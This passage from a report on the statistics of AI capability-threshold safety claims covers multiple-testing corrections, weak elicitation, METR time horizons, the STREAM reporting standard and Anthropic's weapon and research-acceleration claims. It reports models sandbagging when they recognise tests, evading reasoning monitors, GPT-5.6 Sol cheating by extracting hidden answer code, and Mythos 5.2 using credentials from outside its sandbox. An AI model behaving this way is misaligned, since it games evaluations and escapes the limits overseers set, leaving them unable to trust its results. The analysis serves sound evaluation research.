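| No slice shows significant harm, with a Bonferroni correction | 92.7% | 98.9% | 99.7% |
| Every slice passes a non-inferiority test at 5% | 2.9% | 2.6% | 2.6% |
| Every slice passes a non-inferiority test at 5% divided by the number of slices | 2.9% | 0.26% | 0.05% |

The percentages are how often each rule released the harmful update. Under the first rule, the correction makes harm harder to detect, as it did in OpenAI's 2024 study. Under the third, the correction adds protection the joint claim doesn't need and would cause more safe updates to fail.

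### Five separate claims

A developer might instead publish five separate conclusions, and a customer might rely on only one of them. If the model is exactly at the threshold in all five domains and the tests are independent, the chance of at least one false safety conclusion is 1 − 0.95⁵, or about 23%. The developer therefore needs a correction to keep that chance at 5%.

The Bonferroni correction divides the 5% error rate equally among the five claims, leaving 1% for each. For a capability threshold of 1%, this raises the number of clean trials needed per domain from 299 to 459. Holm's method is less strict. It compares the smallest p-value with 1%, the next with 5%/4, then 5%/3 and so on, and stops at the first p-value that exceeds its limit.

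Hemerik (2026), in *Multiple Testing*, also treats Bonferroni and the Simes method as tests of a "global" null hypothesis, the hypothesis that every individual null hypothesis is true. With five p-values, the Simes method compares the smallest with 1%, the second smallest with 2%, and so on up to 5%, and rejects the global null if any p-value is at or below its cutoff. The 5% limit on its error rate holds if the tests are independent or positively related in certain ways, but not under every kind of dependence.

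For safety claims, this global null is "the model is at or above the threshold in all five domains". Rejecting it shows only that at least one domain is below the threshold. To claim safety in all five, a developer needs every test to pass. To claim that particular domains are safe, it needs a method that supports each claim separately. Hommel's method does this for a given domain by applying the Simes test to every group of domains that includes it.

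Suppose the p-values are 0.4%, 1.1%, 2%, 3% and 9%.

| Method | What the developer may claim |
|---|---|
| All five tests must pass at 5% | Nothing about the five together, because 9% is too high |
| Simes, global test | At least one domain is below its threshold |
| Bonferroni | The first domain is below |
| Holm | The first two are below |
| Hommel | The first three are below |
| No correction | The first four are below, but without 5% protection across the claims |

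If the fifth domain fails and the developer leaves it out, announcing that the model is "below the threshold in all four domains," that claim needs a correction for all five domains tested. The developer chose those four because they passed, so the rule for a single joint claim no longer applies.

More powerful methods help only if the analyst corrects for the right group of tests. *Nobody Puts Bonferroni in a Corner* (2026) reports an analysis in which Holm's and Hommel's methods gained about 4.5 percentage points over Bonferroni when the group contained only measures of success. The gain disappeared when the group also included guardrail measures.

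*Predicting LLM Safety Before Release by Simulating Deployment* (2026) corrects for kinds of misalignment that nobody has yet identified by dividing the error allowance by a maximum number of new kinds, fixed in advance. It assumes that an audit will recognise any new kind that appears at least ten times in a sample. If the maximum were ten and the allowance 5%, a kind would have to occur about 20 times per sample on average for the audit's chance of missing it to be 0.5%, compared with 15.7 times without the correction. The correction is necessary for claiming that the audit found every common new kind, but not for claiming that no such kind exists. Auditors would make the second claim wrongly only if the audit missed every such kind, which is no more likely than missing any particular one.

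### Testing many checkpoints and reporting the best

Training produces many checkpoints, which are saved versions of a model. If 20 checkpoints all have a true success rate of 1% and a developer runs 299 trials on each, there is a 64% chance that at least one has no successes, assuming the results are independent. Reporting only that checkpoint would make an ordinary model look unusually safe.

Zhang, Wu and Qian simulated this kind of search with 100 candidate models, all slightly worse than their tolerance allowed. Without a correction, the search released a harmful model 97.5% of the time. Dividing the 5% error allowance among the candidates reduced this to 3.0%. For a threshold of 1%, the same correction means that each of 100 checkpoints needs 757 clean trials instead of 299.

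When each candidate faces several tests, how much testers must correct for multiple testing depends on what they claim. *Certify, Report, or Refuse* (2026) simulated 100 decision rules with a true harm rate of 1.1%, just above a limit of 1%. Its full correction, which divided the error allowance among 500 tests, five for each rule, led to a false certification in at most 0.25% of runs. But a developer that will release a checkpoint only if it passes in every domain needs to correct only for the number of checkpoints.

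Other approaches need fewer trials. The developer can choose one checkpoint using development data, then test it at 5% on new trials, which requires 299 clean trials. It can also fix an order in advance, test each checkpoint at 5% and stop at the first checkpoint that fails. *Statistically Valid Post-Training Hyperparameter Selection From Tuning to Guarantees* (Farzaneh and Simeone, 2026) describes methods that use e-values to search many settings of an AI system in sequence, which can reduce the labelled data required.

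If a developer claims that a model's success rate is below 1% with all ten elicitation methods it tried, no correction for multiple testing is needed, because every test must pass. The highest score among several methods tends to overstate that method's true performance. *Towards Reliable LLM Evaluation* (2026) found this upward bias when researchers used the same benchmark data to choose the best configuration and report its score. For a dangerous capability, this bias makes the model look more dangerous than it is, while choosing the checkpoint with the lowest score makes it look safer.

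A developer whose model fails may retrain it and test again. Each attempt needs new trials, but even then the overall chance of a false pass grows with every attempt. Five independent attempts, each with up to a 5% chance of a false pass, give up to a 23% chance of at least one. One solution is to allow a 2.5% chance on the first attempt, 1.25% on the second, and half as much each time after that, so that the total never exceeds 5%. For a threshold of 1%, the first attempt would then need 368 clean trials, the second 437, and each later one about 69 more than the last.

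## Does a limit on test performance limit the real danger?

A confidence interval covers only chance error, so a developer can run 299 trials without the model succeeding once, correct properly for every interim look at the results and every checkpoint, and still misjudge the danger. The testers may have failed to elicit the model's full ability, or used tasks unlike the real ones. The model may detect the test and perform below its ability. After release, users may become more skilled or find tools that the testers didn't have.

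### How weak elicitation moves the bound

A model's true success rate is its rate with the best methods available to whoever the claim is about. The elicitation shortfall is the part of that rate that a test fails to bring out. If the test brings out a share f of the true rate, and U is the upper bound on the tested rate, the upper bound on the true rate is U/f.

After 299 trials without a success, the 95% upper bound on the success rate in testing is 1%. If the test brings out only half of the true success rate, the upper bound on the true rate is 2%.

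| Share of the true success rate that the test brings out | Bound on the true rate after 299 clean trials | Clean trials needed to claim a true rate below 1% |
|---|---|---|
| All | 1% | 299 |
| Half | 2% | 598 |
| A quarter | 4% | 1,197 |
| A tenth | 10% | 2,995 |
| 7% | 14% | 4,253 |

The last row matches GPT-4 Turbo's rise from 5% to 71% with a better set-up.

More trials can make up for a partial shortfall in test performance if its size is known, but not for a total shortfall. If a task is impossible without a debugger and the testers don't supply one, the tested rate is zero whatever the true rate is, so f is zero and U/f has no finite value. Testers can't tell from a clean result whether the shortfall is partial or total, so they have to estimate f from other evidence.

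For instance, they could take 100 similar but harmless tasks that the model completes with the strongest known methods, then try those tasks with the test's standard procedure. If the model completes 50, the estimate of f is 50%, but sampling error means its lower 97.5% bound is 39.8%. The upper 97.5% bound on the tested rate after 299 clean trials is 1.23%. Each bound is wrong at most 2.5% of the time, so the chance that either is wrong is at most 5%. The 95% bound on the true rate is then 1.23%/0.398, or 3.1%, instead of 2%. This bound still assumes that the shortfall is no larger on dangerous tasks than on harmless ones.

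Outside evaluators often have little time to reduce the shortfall. METR (2026), a non-profit that evaluates AI systems, had 10 business days of access to Claude Opus 5.5 before its release and tested it on five tasks. METR said this work "was not meant to verify claims about compliance" with any specific threshold in Anthropic's policies.

### Can an evaluation set an upper limit at all?

Barnett and Thiergart argued in 2024 that a limit on test performance can't limit the real danger. Besides the GPT-4 Turbo result, they pointed out that a model can learn during a task from the examples and feedback it receives. A model that narrowly fails at every component of a dangerous task may therefore look safe but learn the missing skills in use. Testers also don't look for dangers they haven't thought of. Finally, Barnett and Thiergart doubted that developers could rely on easier skills appearing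 first as a warning of dangerous ones, because a single advance might bring both at once.

By contrast, Redwood Research's *When does capability elicitation bound risk?* defines a capability evaluation as a procedure that puts an upper bound on how badly particular models will score on a measure of risk in a particular setting. The developer first chooses the measure, such as the number of backdoors (hidden ways into a system) that a model inserts into company code each month. It then builds a proxy task, a stand-in for the dangerous one, gets the model to perform it as well as it can, and extrapolates from the result to the real setting. The bound holds only if the assumptions behind these steps are true, so the developer has to state and defend them.

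For misuse by people, the main assumption is that the testers are at least as capable as the attackers. Redwood Research gives the example of a red team of 100 full-time contractors, which is probably larger and more skilled than all the lone terrorists who might use the model. If that team can't get dangerous help from the model, the terrorists probably can't either. Others can check this comparison of labour and skill without knowing the model's maximum capability. The comparison is much harder to make for state attackers, whose abilities are secret.

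The limit can also stop holding when better tools appear after release, and Redwood Research concedes that no red team can stand in for the entire research community. It proposes treating the limit as valid only for a fixed set of conditions and repeating the evaluation as methods improve. This works while the model stays on the developer's servers, where the developer can restrict it after a bad result. The developer loses that control if it publishes the model's weights (the numbers that make up the trained model) or someone steals them.

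The two sides disagree less than they seem to. Barnett and Thiergart accept that an evaluation could rule out misuse in principle, although they thought it extremely likely that the evaluations of 2024 missed dangerous abilities. Redwood Research calls the effectiveness of elicitation "a messy empirical question". Barnett and Thiergart are right that no test provides an unconditional limit, but a conditional one is still useful. For example, a test that limits the measured success rate to 1% supports the claim "below 2%, provided the test brought out at least half of the true success rate". Someone who suspects that it brought out only a tenth can read the claim as "below 10%".

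### Why failure on an easier task counts for more

*The Singapore Consensus* (Song, Xue and colleagues, 2025) defines validity as how well a tool measures what it claims to measure. No proxy task matches the real one exactly. For a claim that a model lacks a capability, the important question is whether the proxy or the real task is harder.

If the real task requires everything the proxy requires and more, the model can't succeed at the real task more often than at the proxy, so an upper bound of 1% on its proxy success rate also holds for the real task. If the proxy is harder than the real task, no such bound follows, because a model that never completes the proxy might still complete the real task 30% of the time. Success on a harder proxy is, however, better evidence that a model is dangerous than success on an easier one.

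A single necessary step can serve as the easier task. Suppose an attack takes five steps and a model fails one of them in all 299 independent trials. Then, with 95% confidence, the model's chance of carrying out the whole attack alone is below 1%, however good it is at the other four steps. The argument fails if the step can be avoided or a person can do it instead, so it is better evidence about what a model can do alone than about uplift.

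The easier task also has to be easier for the model, and the time a task takes people is only a rough guide to that. METR's *Task-Completion Time Horizons of Frontier AI Models* reports that, on tasks that take a human expert between 90 minutes and three hours, GPT-5 always succeeded on about a third, always failed on another third, and had mixed results on the rest. Fithian (2026), in *On the estimation and validity of AI time horizons*, reanalysed the results of 26 AI systems on 228 of METR's tasks and found that difficulty for the systems hardly rises between about 2 and 30 minutes of human time. Failure on a five-minute task is therefore weaker evidence that a model would fail 25-minute tasks than the times suggest. Testers can check which task is easier by seeing whether other models that complete the supposedly harder one nearly always complete the easier one too.

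Easy proxy tasks stop being useful as models improve. Once a model passes one, testers can no longer cite its failure as evidence of safety, and they have to move to harder tasks, where failure is less reassuring.

### When a model recognises the test

A model may behave differently when its instructions look like a test, and may underperform on purpose, which researchers call sandbagging. In the simplest case, the model recognises a share r of the trials and deliberately fails all of those. The bound on its true rate is then U/(1 − r), by the same arithmetic as for weak elicitation. If U is 1%, the bound is 2% when the model recognises half of the trials and 10% when it recognises nine in ten.

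These shortfalls multiply. If the test brings out half of the true success rate, and the model also recognises a fifth of the trials as tests and fails them, a measured bound of 1% rises to 1%/(0.5 × 0.8) = 2.5%. If better tools double the success rate after release, the bound becomes 5%.

The possibility of complete underperformance also limits how much any test can reassure. Suppose there is a 20% chance beforehand that a model is above the danger threshold, and a 10% chance that such a model would hide this completely. Even if the test catches every dangerous model that tries its best and passes every safe one, the probability of danger after a pass is

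(0.2 × 0.1)/(0.2 × 0.1 + 0.8) = 2.4%.

No number of further trials would lower this figure. It would fall below the 1% limit that follows from weighting the two kinds of error 99 to 1 only if the chance of complete concealment were below about 4%. Evidence for that has to come from outside the test scores.

One source of evidence is the model's written reasoning. METR's *Progress Report June-August 2025* (2025) describes an AI review of GPT-5's reasoning, which helped METR judge that the model was unlikely to be underperforming strategically. OpenAI also answered a checklist of questions about whether the measurements could be misleading. Reviewing the reasoning is useful only if it reveals what the model is doing, which has become less certain. *GPT-6.2 Astra and Sol*, by the blogger thezvi, quotes OpenAI's report that GPT-6.2 Astra, released in November 2026, showed more signs of recognising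 evaluations than GPT-6 Astra did and was better in some tests at evading the systems that monitor its reasoning.

Unusual scores can be another clue. Redwood Research suggests checking whether a model falls below the trend of earlier models or does unusually badly at one kind of task. According to thezvi, GPT-6.2 Astra's results on some biology tests were slightly worse than before. A small drop could be due to chance, refusals or the model holding back, and the scores alone aren't enough to tell which.

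Testers can also train the model on similar dangerous tasks, so that holding back earns it a lower reward. Redwood Research imagines ten such tasks, five chosen at random for training and five for the test. If the model holds back on only one of the ten, there is a 50% chance that training misses that task. If it holds back on three, the chance that training misses all three is 8%. Training is therefore better at removing widespread underperformance than underperformance on only a few tasks. Redwood Research and Barnett and Thiergart agree that training can also fail if the model's best work is beyond what human graders can recognise or demonstrate.

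Redwood Research's earlier argument that models were barely capable of planning to deceive testers is weaker now. METR (2026) reported in June that OpenAI's GPT-5.6 Sol reasoned about the evaluation environment and cheated openly. METR found it reassuring that OpenAI had detected and reported such behaviour, but said it might become more worried if future models misbehaved much less, because they could have learned to avoid detection.

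### METR's time horizons

METR's time horizon is the task length introduced at the start, usually stated at 50% reliability. It measures how long a skilled person would take, and the model itself usually works several times faster. The tasks come mainly from software engineering, machine learning and cybersecurity, so the result doesn't support claims about biology.

METR runs a model six times on each task, then fits a curve in which the log-odds of success fall linearly with the logarithm of the time a human needs for the task. The time horizon is the human time at which this curve crosses 50%. If the model still completes most of the longest tasks, its time horizon is longer than any task in the data.

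Suppose a model completes 80% of four-hour tasks and 65% of 16-hour tasks, and the test includes no tasks longer than 16 hours. Extending the curve gives a time horizon of 49 hours. If the success rate on 16-hour tasks were 60%, the estimate would be 28 hours, and if it were 70%, 141 hours. If the test had 20 tasks of 16 hours each, the result of a single task would change the success rate by five percentage points.

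METR reached this ceiling in 2026. When it added an early version of Claude Mythos Preview in May, it warned that measurements above 16 hours were unreliable with its tasks. METR had evaluated GPT-5.1-Codex-Max in 2025, when the tasks were still hard enough. The table compares the results with a claim that the time horizon is below eight hours.

| Model | 50% time horizon | Interval | "Below 8 hours" |
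|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-5.1-Codex-Max | 2.7 hours | 1.25 to 5.8 hours | Supported |
| Claude Mythos Preview | at least 16 hours | 8.5 to 55 hours | Contradicted |
| GPT-5.6 Sol, cheating counted as failure | 11.3 hours | 5 to 40 hours | Inconclusive |
| GPT-5.6 Sol, cheating attempts discarded | 71 hours | 13 to 11,400 hours | Contradicted |
| GPT-5.6 Sol, cheating counted as success | over 270 hours | none given | No support |

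For Claude Mythos Preview, the lower end of the interval is more trustworthy than the upper end because it lies within the range that the tasks cover well. The result therefore supports a claim of "above 8 hours" on tasks of this kind. It gives weaker support to a claim of "below 60 hours", because the interval's upper end of 55 hours depends on the shape of the curve where METR has little data.

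GPT-5.6 Sol's figures depend mostly on how METR treats cheating. In one task, for example, the model extracted hidden source code that contained the expected answer. METR normally counts such attempts as failures, which is cautious if the aim is to show that a model is capable. The same rule favours a developer who claims that a model stays below a threshold, because a model that cheated might also have been able to do the task honestly. Discarding these attempts avoids assuming that it couldn't, but leaves several informative long tasks with no data. Counting them as successes gives the worst case, and in a test of hacking ability, finding the hidden code might be the dangerous skill being tested. METR considered none of the three figures robust, so none can support an upper limit on the model's capabilities.

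METR nevertheless judged that GPT-5.6 Sol would not enable fully automated AI research. It based this on other benchmark scores from OpenAI and on the long-term trend, which suggested that the model was not far beyond the best existing ones. This is reasonable evidence, but it has no stated error rate. It also compares the model with other models, so it limits the danger only if those models are below the threshold.

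Even a well-measured time horizon is a poor safety limit if attackers can try repeatedly. Suppose a model's 50% time horizon is eight hours and its odds of success halve each time the task length doubles. On a 40-hour task, its odds are 1 to 5, a success rate of 17%. In ten independent attempts, it would have an 84% chance of succeeding at least once. A developer worried about week-long attacks should set a threshold for the success rate on tasks of that length.

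### Real work and longer tasks

METR's tasks have clear instructions and automatic scoring, and most real work has neither. OpenAI's *Research acceleration* (2026) estimates that in October its agents completed 46% of the company's research tasks that would take a person two to four hours, and 35% of those that would take four to eight hours. In *The Most Important Charts in AI are Wrong*, the technology writer Ramez Naam estimates that the length of task AI can complete with 80% reliability is about 9 minutes inside Google and 16 minutes inside OpenAI, after adjusting OpenAI's figures for unclear tasks and faulty tools. Estimates based on METR's chart were 41 and 33 times as long, respectively. In *How good are Fable 5.2 and GPT-6.2 Astra at real work?*, Kelly Hong (2026) tested six models on work from the research institute Epoch AI, and none met the institute's standard for an employee.

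Part of the gap comes from how METR measures human time. It times skilled people who are new to the task, and someone who already knows the project would often be much faster. But the rest of the gap suggests that METR's tasks are easier than real research, so they would be good proxies for ruling out a capability if the leading models still failed them.

Success rates on real work can fill some of that gap, but they aren't upper limits either. They come from everyday use, in which researchers choose what to delegate and nobody is trying to draw out the model's full ability. They also rise quickly. OpenAI's estimate for tasks of two to four hours was 23% in March and had doubled by October.

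In November 2026, METR published new measurements in *AI R&D-relevant model capabilities are improving rapidly* (Kinniment, Shetty and colleagues, 2026). According to Newsroom America's *METR's Updated Time Horizon Plot Shows AI Gains Continue on Verifiable Tasks* (2026), the update included much longer tasks and more open-ended ones. In *AI Can Now Finish a Week's Worth of Human Work*, Faisal (2026) relays a report that recent models, including GPT-6 Astra, can complete tasks that take a person about a working week. This is an estimate, so it doesn't set an upper bound on what the models can do.

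One of the open-ended results is more useful for a safety claim. METR asked models to design new AI evaluations, and its staff judged none of the designs useful. Designing evaluations is a part of AI research, so a model that can't do it probably can't automate the whole process. The strength of this evidence depends on the number of designs and on how well the models' abilities were elicited. If the models had produced 20 independent designs, the upper bound on the rate of useful ones would be 14%.

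Any limit on time horizons also needs a short expiry date. Faisal gives a doubling time of about 3.6 months for the leading models, so their time horizons would grow by a factor of about 3.2 in six months. If a developer expects its own models to improve at that pace and wants to claim that they will stay below 40 hours until a test six months from now, it needs an upper bound of about 12.6 hours today.

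## How should reports state these claims, and how do they state them now?

Readers can check a claim such as "below 2%, provided that the test brought out at least half of the true success rate" only if the developer also publishes the threshold, the number of trials and the evidence that the test met this condition. Model reports often omit these details. McCaslin, Alaga and colleagues (2025), in *STREAM (ChemBio)*, proposed a standard for what the reports should contain, after consulting 23 experts from governments, AI companies, universities and civil society.

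### What the STREAM standard asks for

The first version of STREAM has 28 criteria for reporting benchmark tests of chemical and biological capabilities. For each criterion, a grader awards one point, half a point or nothing. Four of the criteria matter most for a threshold safety claim.

| Subject | For half a point, the report gives | For a full point, it also gives |
|---|---|---|
| Meaning of the score | Whether a score could be strong evidence that the model has or lacks the capability | The scores that would rule the capability in or out, the reasons, and whether the developer chose them before the test |
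| Uncertainty | A confidence interval or similar measure | The number of runs |
| Elicitation | The prompts, tools and sampling methods in outline | The details, including limits on time and computing |
| Falsification | The results that would have changed the conclusion | Whether the developer registered this beforehand, in public or with a credible third party |

McCaslin and colleagues illustrate the criteria with invented examples. In one, a developer registers in advance that a score below 60% would be strong evidence against expert-level skill at solving laboratory problems. Science undergraduates score 60%, and the multiple-choice questions are probably much easier than real laboratory work, so a model that scores below 60% probably lacks the skill. A score of 60% or more would be only minor evidence of danger and would call for further tests.

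In another example, a model averages 47.3% over ten runs, with a 95% interval from 42.1% to 52.5%, and scores 68.8% in its best run. If the 60% limit applied to this test, the model would pass on its average but fail on its best run. A developer therefore has to say beforehand whether the limit covers the average or the best run. McCaslin and colleagues want reports to include the maximum where it is informative, because a single dangerous answer can do great harm. If the limit covers the best run, the developer also has to fix the number of runs, since more runs tend to produce a higher maximum.

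The interval in that example may be too narrow for a safety claim. Its width is about what ten runs with the example's standard deviation of 8.2 points would give, so it seems to cover only variation between runs of the same questions. On a test of 48 questions, the size in another STREAM example, the choice of questions could add an error of up to 14 points either way, enough to push the interval's upper end past 60%. NIST AI 800-3 distinguishes benchmark accuracy from generalized accuracy. STREAM lets the evaluator choose the interval, so a report could earn full marks with an interval for benchmark accuracy even if its claim is about generalized accuracy.

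The example for falsification has a similar gap. Before testing, a developer tells the British and American AI institutes that it will raise the model's risk level if at least three of five conditions hold. One condition is that the model increases novices' success by at least 30 percentage points. Registering the rule prevents the developer from moving the threshold later, but the rule compares only the estimate with the threshold and ignores the upper confidence bound. If the true increase were exactly 30 points, about half of trials would give a lower estimate, however large the trials were. If each of the five conditions independently had a 50% chance of missing a dangerous model, the whole rule would also miss it half the time.

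STREAM grades only reporting, and McCaslin and colleagues warn against using the grades to judge whether a model is safe. A developer could earn every point for a badly flawed test if it described the test fully enough for readers to find the flaws.

The first version also covers human uplift trials only briefly, in an appendix. *Principles and Guidelines for Randomized Controlled Trials in AI Evaluation* gives 33 guidelines for these trials. It recommends that researchers state which people, tasks, organisations and AI systems their findings are meant to apply to, and that they treat a single study as evidence about one set-up.

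NIST released a draft of separate guidance, NIST AI 800-2, in January 2026 and took comments until the end of March. According to NIST's *Towards Best Practices for Automated Benchmark Evaluations*, the draft has three parts, on defining the aim of an evaluation and choosing benchmarks, on running them, and on analysing and reporting the results. This order suits threshold claims because a developer that first decides what it needs to rule out is less likely to choose a benchmark just because it is convenient. The guidance is voluntary and covers only automated benchmarks, which NIST says cannot serve every purpose of evaluation.

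### Three reports from spring 2025

Reed, McCaslin and Righetti (2025), in *What do model reports say about their ChemBio benchmark evaluations?*, compared OpenAI's report on o3, Anthropic's on Claude 4 and Google DeepMind's on Gemini 2.5 Pro with STREAM. They chose these reports because they were among the most detailed at the time. For most of the tests, two analysts graded the reporting independently, and all three authors then discussed the grades and settled the few remaining disagreements by vote. Before finalising the results, they invited each company's safety team to object.

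No report came close to meeting the whole standard. OpenAI's report at least partly met 11 of the 20 applicable criteria for its test on laboratory protocols, but only 8 of 22 for its long-form questions on biological risk. Anthropic's report met at most 11 of 23 for any test, and Google's at most 5 of 19. Reed and colleagues also took the best grade any report earned on each criterion. By that measure, the reports together fully met eight of the 23 criteria, partly met another eight, and did not meet the other seven.

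One of those seven was falsification. The three reports gave scores and verdicts, but none specified concrete results that would have overturned its conclusions about the model's capabilities.

All three reports used a version of the Virology Capabilities Test, in which models solve problems in laboratory work. Google gave confidence intervals but no scores for human experts, while OpenAI and Anthropic gave human scores but no labelled intervals. A report needs both to support a claim that a model is "below expert level". When Reed and colleagues added human scores to Google's results, Gemini 2.5 Pro beat the experts on three tests and was plausibly within the margin of error on the other three, so none of the six results would clearly support that claim. The virology comparison is rough because the experts took a harder version of the test.

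An unchanged test score supports the claim that a model is "no more capable than the last model" only if a better model could have scored higher. In OpenAI's o3 report, o3 and its predecessor o1 both scored 59% on the virology test, which used single-answer questions. SecureBio, the organisation behind the test, later used its recommended format, in which a model must pick out every correct answer, and o3 scored 44% while o1 scored 35%. OpenAI published its report before SecureBio recommended this harder format, so it could hardly have known that the format would reveal a difference.

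Reed and both co-authors also helped write STREAM, so their comparison is not an outside check on the standard. The reports it grades came out before STREAM, so the grades don't show how developers have responded to it. The comparison also left out uplift trials and red teaming, which may provide a report's best evidence. In *GPT 5.5*, thezvi found OpenAI's later report on GPT-5.5 much shorter than Anthropic's, but a short report can still support a threshold claim if it contains the right numbers.

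### Anthropic's claims about weapons

Anthropic's policy has two thresholds for chemical and biological weapons, CB-1 for synthesizing known kinds of weapon and CB-2 for synthesizing novel ones. Anthropic's *System Card* (2026) for Claude Opus 5.5 treats the model as having CB-1 but not CB-2 capabilities.

The argument that Opus 5.5 is "below CB-2" is mainly a comparison with an earlier model, Claude Mythos 5.1. Opus 5.5's results differed only modestly from Mythos 5.1's, and it didn't improve on several weaknesses that Anthropic had considered disqualifying in the earlier model. Anthropic says these weaknesses limit how far Opus 5.5 can replace scarce human experts. The card's executive summary gives no cut-off score, success rate or interval for this claim, so readers have to rely on Anthropic's judgement of what "modestly" means and which weaknesses disqualify a model. In July, Anthropic's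 *System Card* (2026) for Claude Opus 5 also used a comparison, describing Opus 5 as no more capable overall than Claude Fable 5.

Such comparisons can be sound if the earlier model was far below the threshold, but they can hide small gains that add up over several models, which McCaslin and colleagues call "ratcheting". The threshold can also change. Anthropic's August 2026 *Risk Report* lists updated thresholds for novel weapons and for the automation of AI research, so any claim that a model is below either one needs to include the threshold's version.

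In November, Anthropic released Claude Mythos 5.2. According to Anthropic's *Introducing Claude Fable 5.2 and Claude Mythos 5.2* (2026), it is the same underlying model as Fable 5.2, which has stronger safeguards for biology and cybersecurity. Its system card describes an exercise in which experts worked with the model on two scenarios, one about bacteriophages (viruses that infect bacteria) and one about rare earths. thezvi, in *Fable and Mythos 5.2*, quotes these results:

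| Measure | Result with Mythos 5.2 |
|---|---|
| Graders' estimate of the time needed to reproduce the work without the model | 15 working days, against 8.4 for Opus 5.5 |
| Participants who said they couldn't have finished within 16 hours without it | 13 of 16 (bacteriophages) and 14 of 16 (rare earths) |
| Highest score for feasibility that any report has received so far | 3 out of 10 |

The first two rows measure uplift, but they depend on what graders and participants estimated would have happened without the model. A randomised control group would have shown what experts actually achieve without it. If the participants worked for 16 hours and a working day is eight hours, the graders' estimate implies the model made the work about 7.5 times as fast. The graders' estimate of the time needed without the model rose by nearly 80% in the seven weeks between the two models.

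The third row is more reassuring because it suggests the plans would not have worked. But it is unclear which quantity CB-2 limits. If the threshold were a feasibility score of 5, and 16 independent reports had all scored below it, the 95% upper bound on the share of reports reaching 5 would be 17%. If the threshold were a tenfold saving of time, the relevant figure would be the 7.5, which has no interval.

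Anthropic also gave qualitative reasons. Mythos 5.2 cited papers that were only superficially relevant and overestimated the novelty of small variations on existing work. These are good reasons to doubt that it can replace an expert in designing a new weapon. thezvi agreed with Anthropic that the model hadn't reached CB-2, but asked what higher number would have triggered the threshold, which is essentially STREAM's criterion on falsification.

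The Opus 5.5 card's wording on cyberattacks is weaker still. Anthropic says it sees "no indication that [the model] can develop novel offensive capabilities". Like a finding of "no significant difference", this supports a safety claim only to the extent that the tests were likely to reveal such capabilities if the model had them.

A test of Mythos 5.2's behaviour came closer to supporting a threshold claim. Help Net Security's *Claude Mythos 5.2 arrives with stronger bug hunting and less sandbox-breaking behavior* (2026) reports that Anthropic ran more than 1,800 scenarios in a deliberately weakened sandbox, an environment meant to isolate a model from other systems. The model used credentials or files from outside the sandbox in 3.1% of the scenarios. If that was 56 of 1,800 independent scenarios, the 95% upper bound on the rate is about 3.9%. Chance could easily explain the difference from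 Opus 5.5's 3.3%, but not the drop from Mythos 5.1's 21%. To make a threshold claim from these figures, Anthropic would have to say what rate is too high.

It would also have to state an assumption about whether the model recognises tests. Fable 5.2 and Mythos 5.2 said more often than any other recent Claude model that they suspected they were being evaluated. If the model recognised half of the scenarios as tests and stayed inside the sandbox in all of those, the upper bound on its rate of leaving the sandbox in unrecognised scenarios would be about 7.8%.

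### Has AI doubled the pace of Anthropic's research?

Anthropic's claim about AI research has a numerical threshold. The Opus 5.5 card says the company's own data "do not show a sustained AI-attributable 2× acceleration" in how fast it develops models. The card also says that the model is far from being able to substitute for Anthropic's research scientists and engineers, and that external testing was consistent with this.

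For its *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026* (2026), METR examined the question from August to October 2026 with access to internal data and staff. Its main measure was Anthropic's version of the Epoch Capabilities Index, which combines scores from many benchmarks. According to The Indian Express' *How is Anthropic using AI to speed up its own development?*, METR found that the index had grown 1.9 times as fast since October 2025 as before, with a 95% interval from 1.5 to 2.8.

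The threshold concerns only the part of the acceleration that AI caused. Infobae's *Anthropic no ha puesto freno a la IA* (2026) reports that METR put this share at about 80%, with great uncertainty. At 80%, the estimated pace due to AI is 1 + 0.8 × 0.9, or about 1.7 times the earlier pace, and the interval becomes 1.4 to 2.4. The data are therefore compatible with values on both sides of 2, even before allowing for the uncertainty in the 80%.

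People who studied this evidence reached different conclusions. In its *Review of the "Risks from automated R&D" section in Anthropic's Risk Report* (2026), METR agrees that catastrophic risks from Anthropic's July models were low, but finds it plausible that those models had already crossed the company's early-warning threshold. METR's Ajeya Cotra, quoted in thezvi's *AI R&D Is Accelerating Towards Potential RSI in 2027*, thought from her reading of METR's report and Anthropic's policy that the threshold for "dramatic acceleration" had been crossed. thezvi rejected Anthropic's November decision that Mythos 5.2 did not trigger the threshold.

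Part of the disagreement is about what to measure. Anthropic's staff estimated in informal polls that the latest internal model made them about 12 times as productive. METR treated this as very weak evidence, because people put little effort into their answers and one person's productivity gain is not the same as a faster pace for the whole company. The index may exaggerate real progress because it covers tasks that are easy to verify, and growth before October 2025 may have been unusually slow. It may instead understate the effect if automating more research tasks speeds up progress further.

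A claim about the pace of research also needs a date and a list of the models behind it, because the pace describes a company's research as a whole and not a single model. thezvi notes that METR's estimate refers to an internal system called Model 4, whereas Mythos 5.2 is a variant of the earlier Model 3. The published estimates have also risen quickly. thezvi gives the figure in the Opus 5.5 card as at least 1.5, and Infobae gives 1.7 for the later Claude Haiku 5.5 card. METR's figure was higher than 1.7 because it included data from newer, unreleased models.

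### A model statement

The table below shows how a developer could state a threshold safety claim. The case is invented.

| Part | Statement |
|---|---|
| Quantity | The share of single attempts in which the model breaks into a company network without human help |
| Population | Networks of small companies, attacked by people with no more skill or money than the test team |
| Threshold and its source | 2%, which a government agency derived from estimates of attacks and tolerable harm, and published before the test |
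| Null hypothesis | The true success rate is 2% or more |
| Design | 628 test networks drawn independently, one attempt on each, with a 5% error rate and no early stopping |
| Elicitation | A version without safeguards, prepared by five engineers over six weeks. On similar harmless tasks, the same procedure brought out at least half of the success rate of the best known methods |
| Estimate | One success in 628 attempts, or 0.16% |
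| Upper bound (95%) | 0.75% with the test procedure, and 1.5% if the procedure brings out half of the true rate |
| Assumptions | The test networks are no harder than real ones, the model didn't hold back, and elicitation works as well on dangerous tasks as on harmless ones |
| Verdict | Below the threshold, until a new test in three months |

The developer fixes the rules for the verdict in advance. The verdict is "below" if the upper bound, after the allowance for elicitation, is under the threshold, and "above" if the lower bound is over it. Otherwise it is "undecided". The lower bound needs no such allowance if the successes are real, because weak elicitation can only make the model look less capable.

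| Successes in 628 attempts | Verdict |
|---|---|
| 0 to 2 | Below 2% |
| 3 to 19 | Undecided |
| 20 or more | Above 2% |

If the assumptions hold, a model with a true rate of 2% or more gets the verdict "below" at most 5% of the time, and a model at or under 2% gets "above" at most 5% of the time. The report should also state the test's power. If the test elicits half of the true rate, a model with a true rate of 1%, well under the threshold, would get "below" only 39% of the time.

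Without the third verdict, "undecided", a developer would have to report an inconclusive test as "not above", which sounds like evidence of safety. After an undecided result, the developer can run more trials if its plan allows for them, or adopt stricter safeguards without proof of danger, as Anthropic did with Claude Opus 4.

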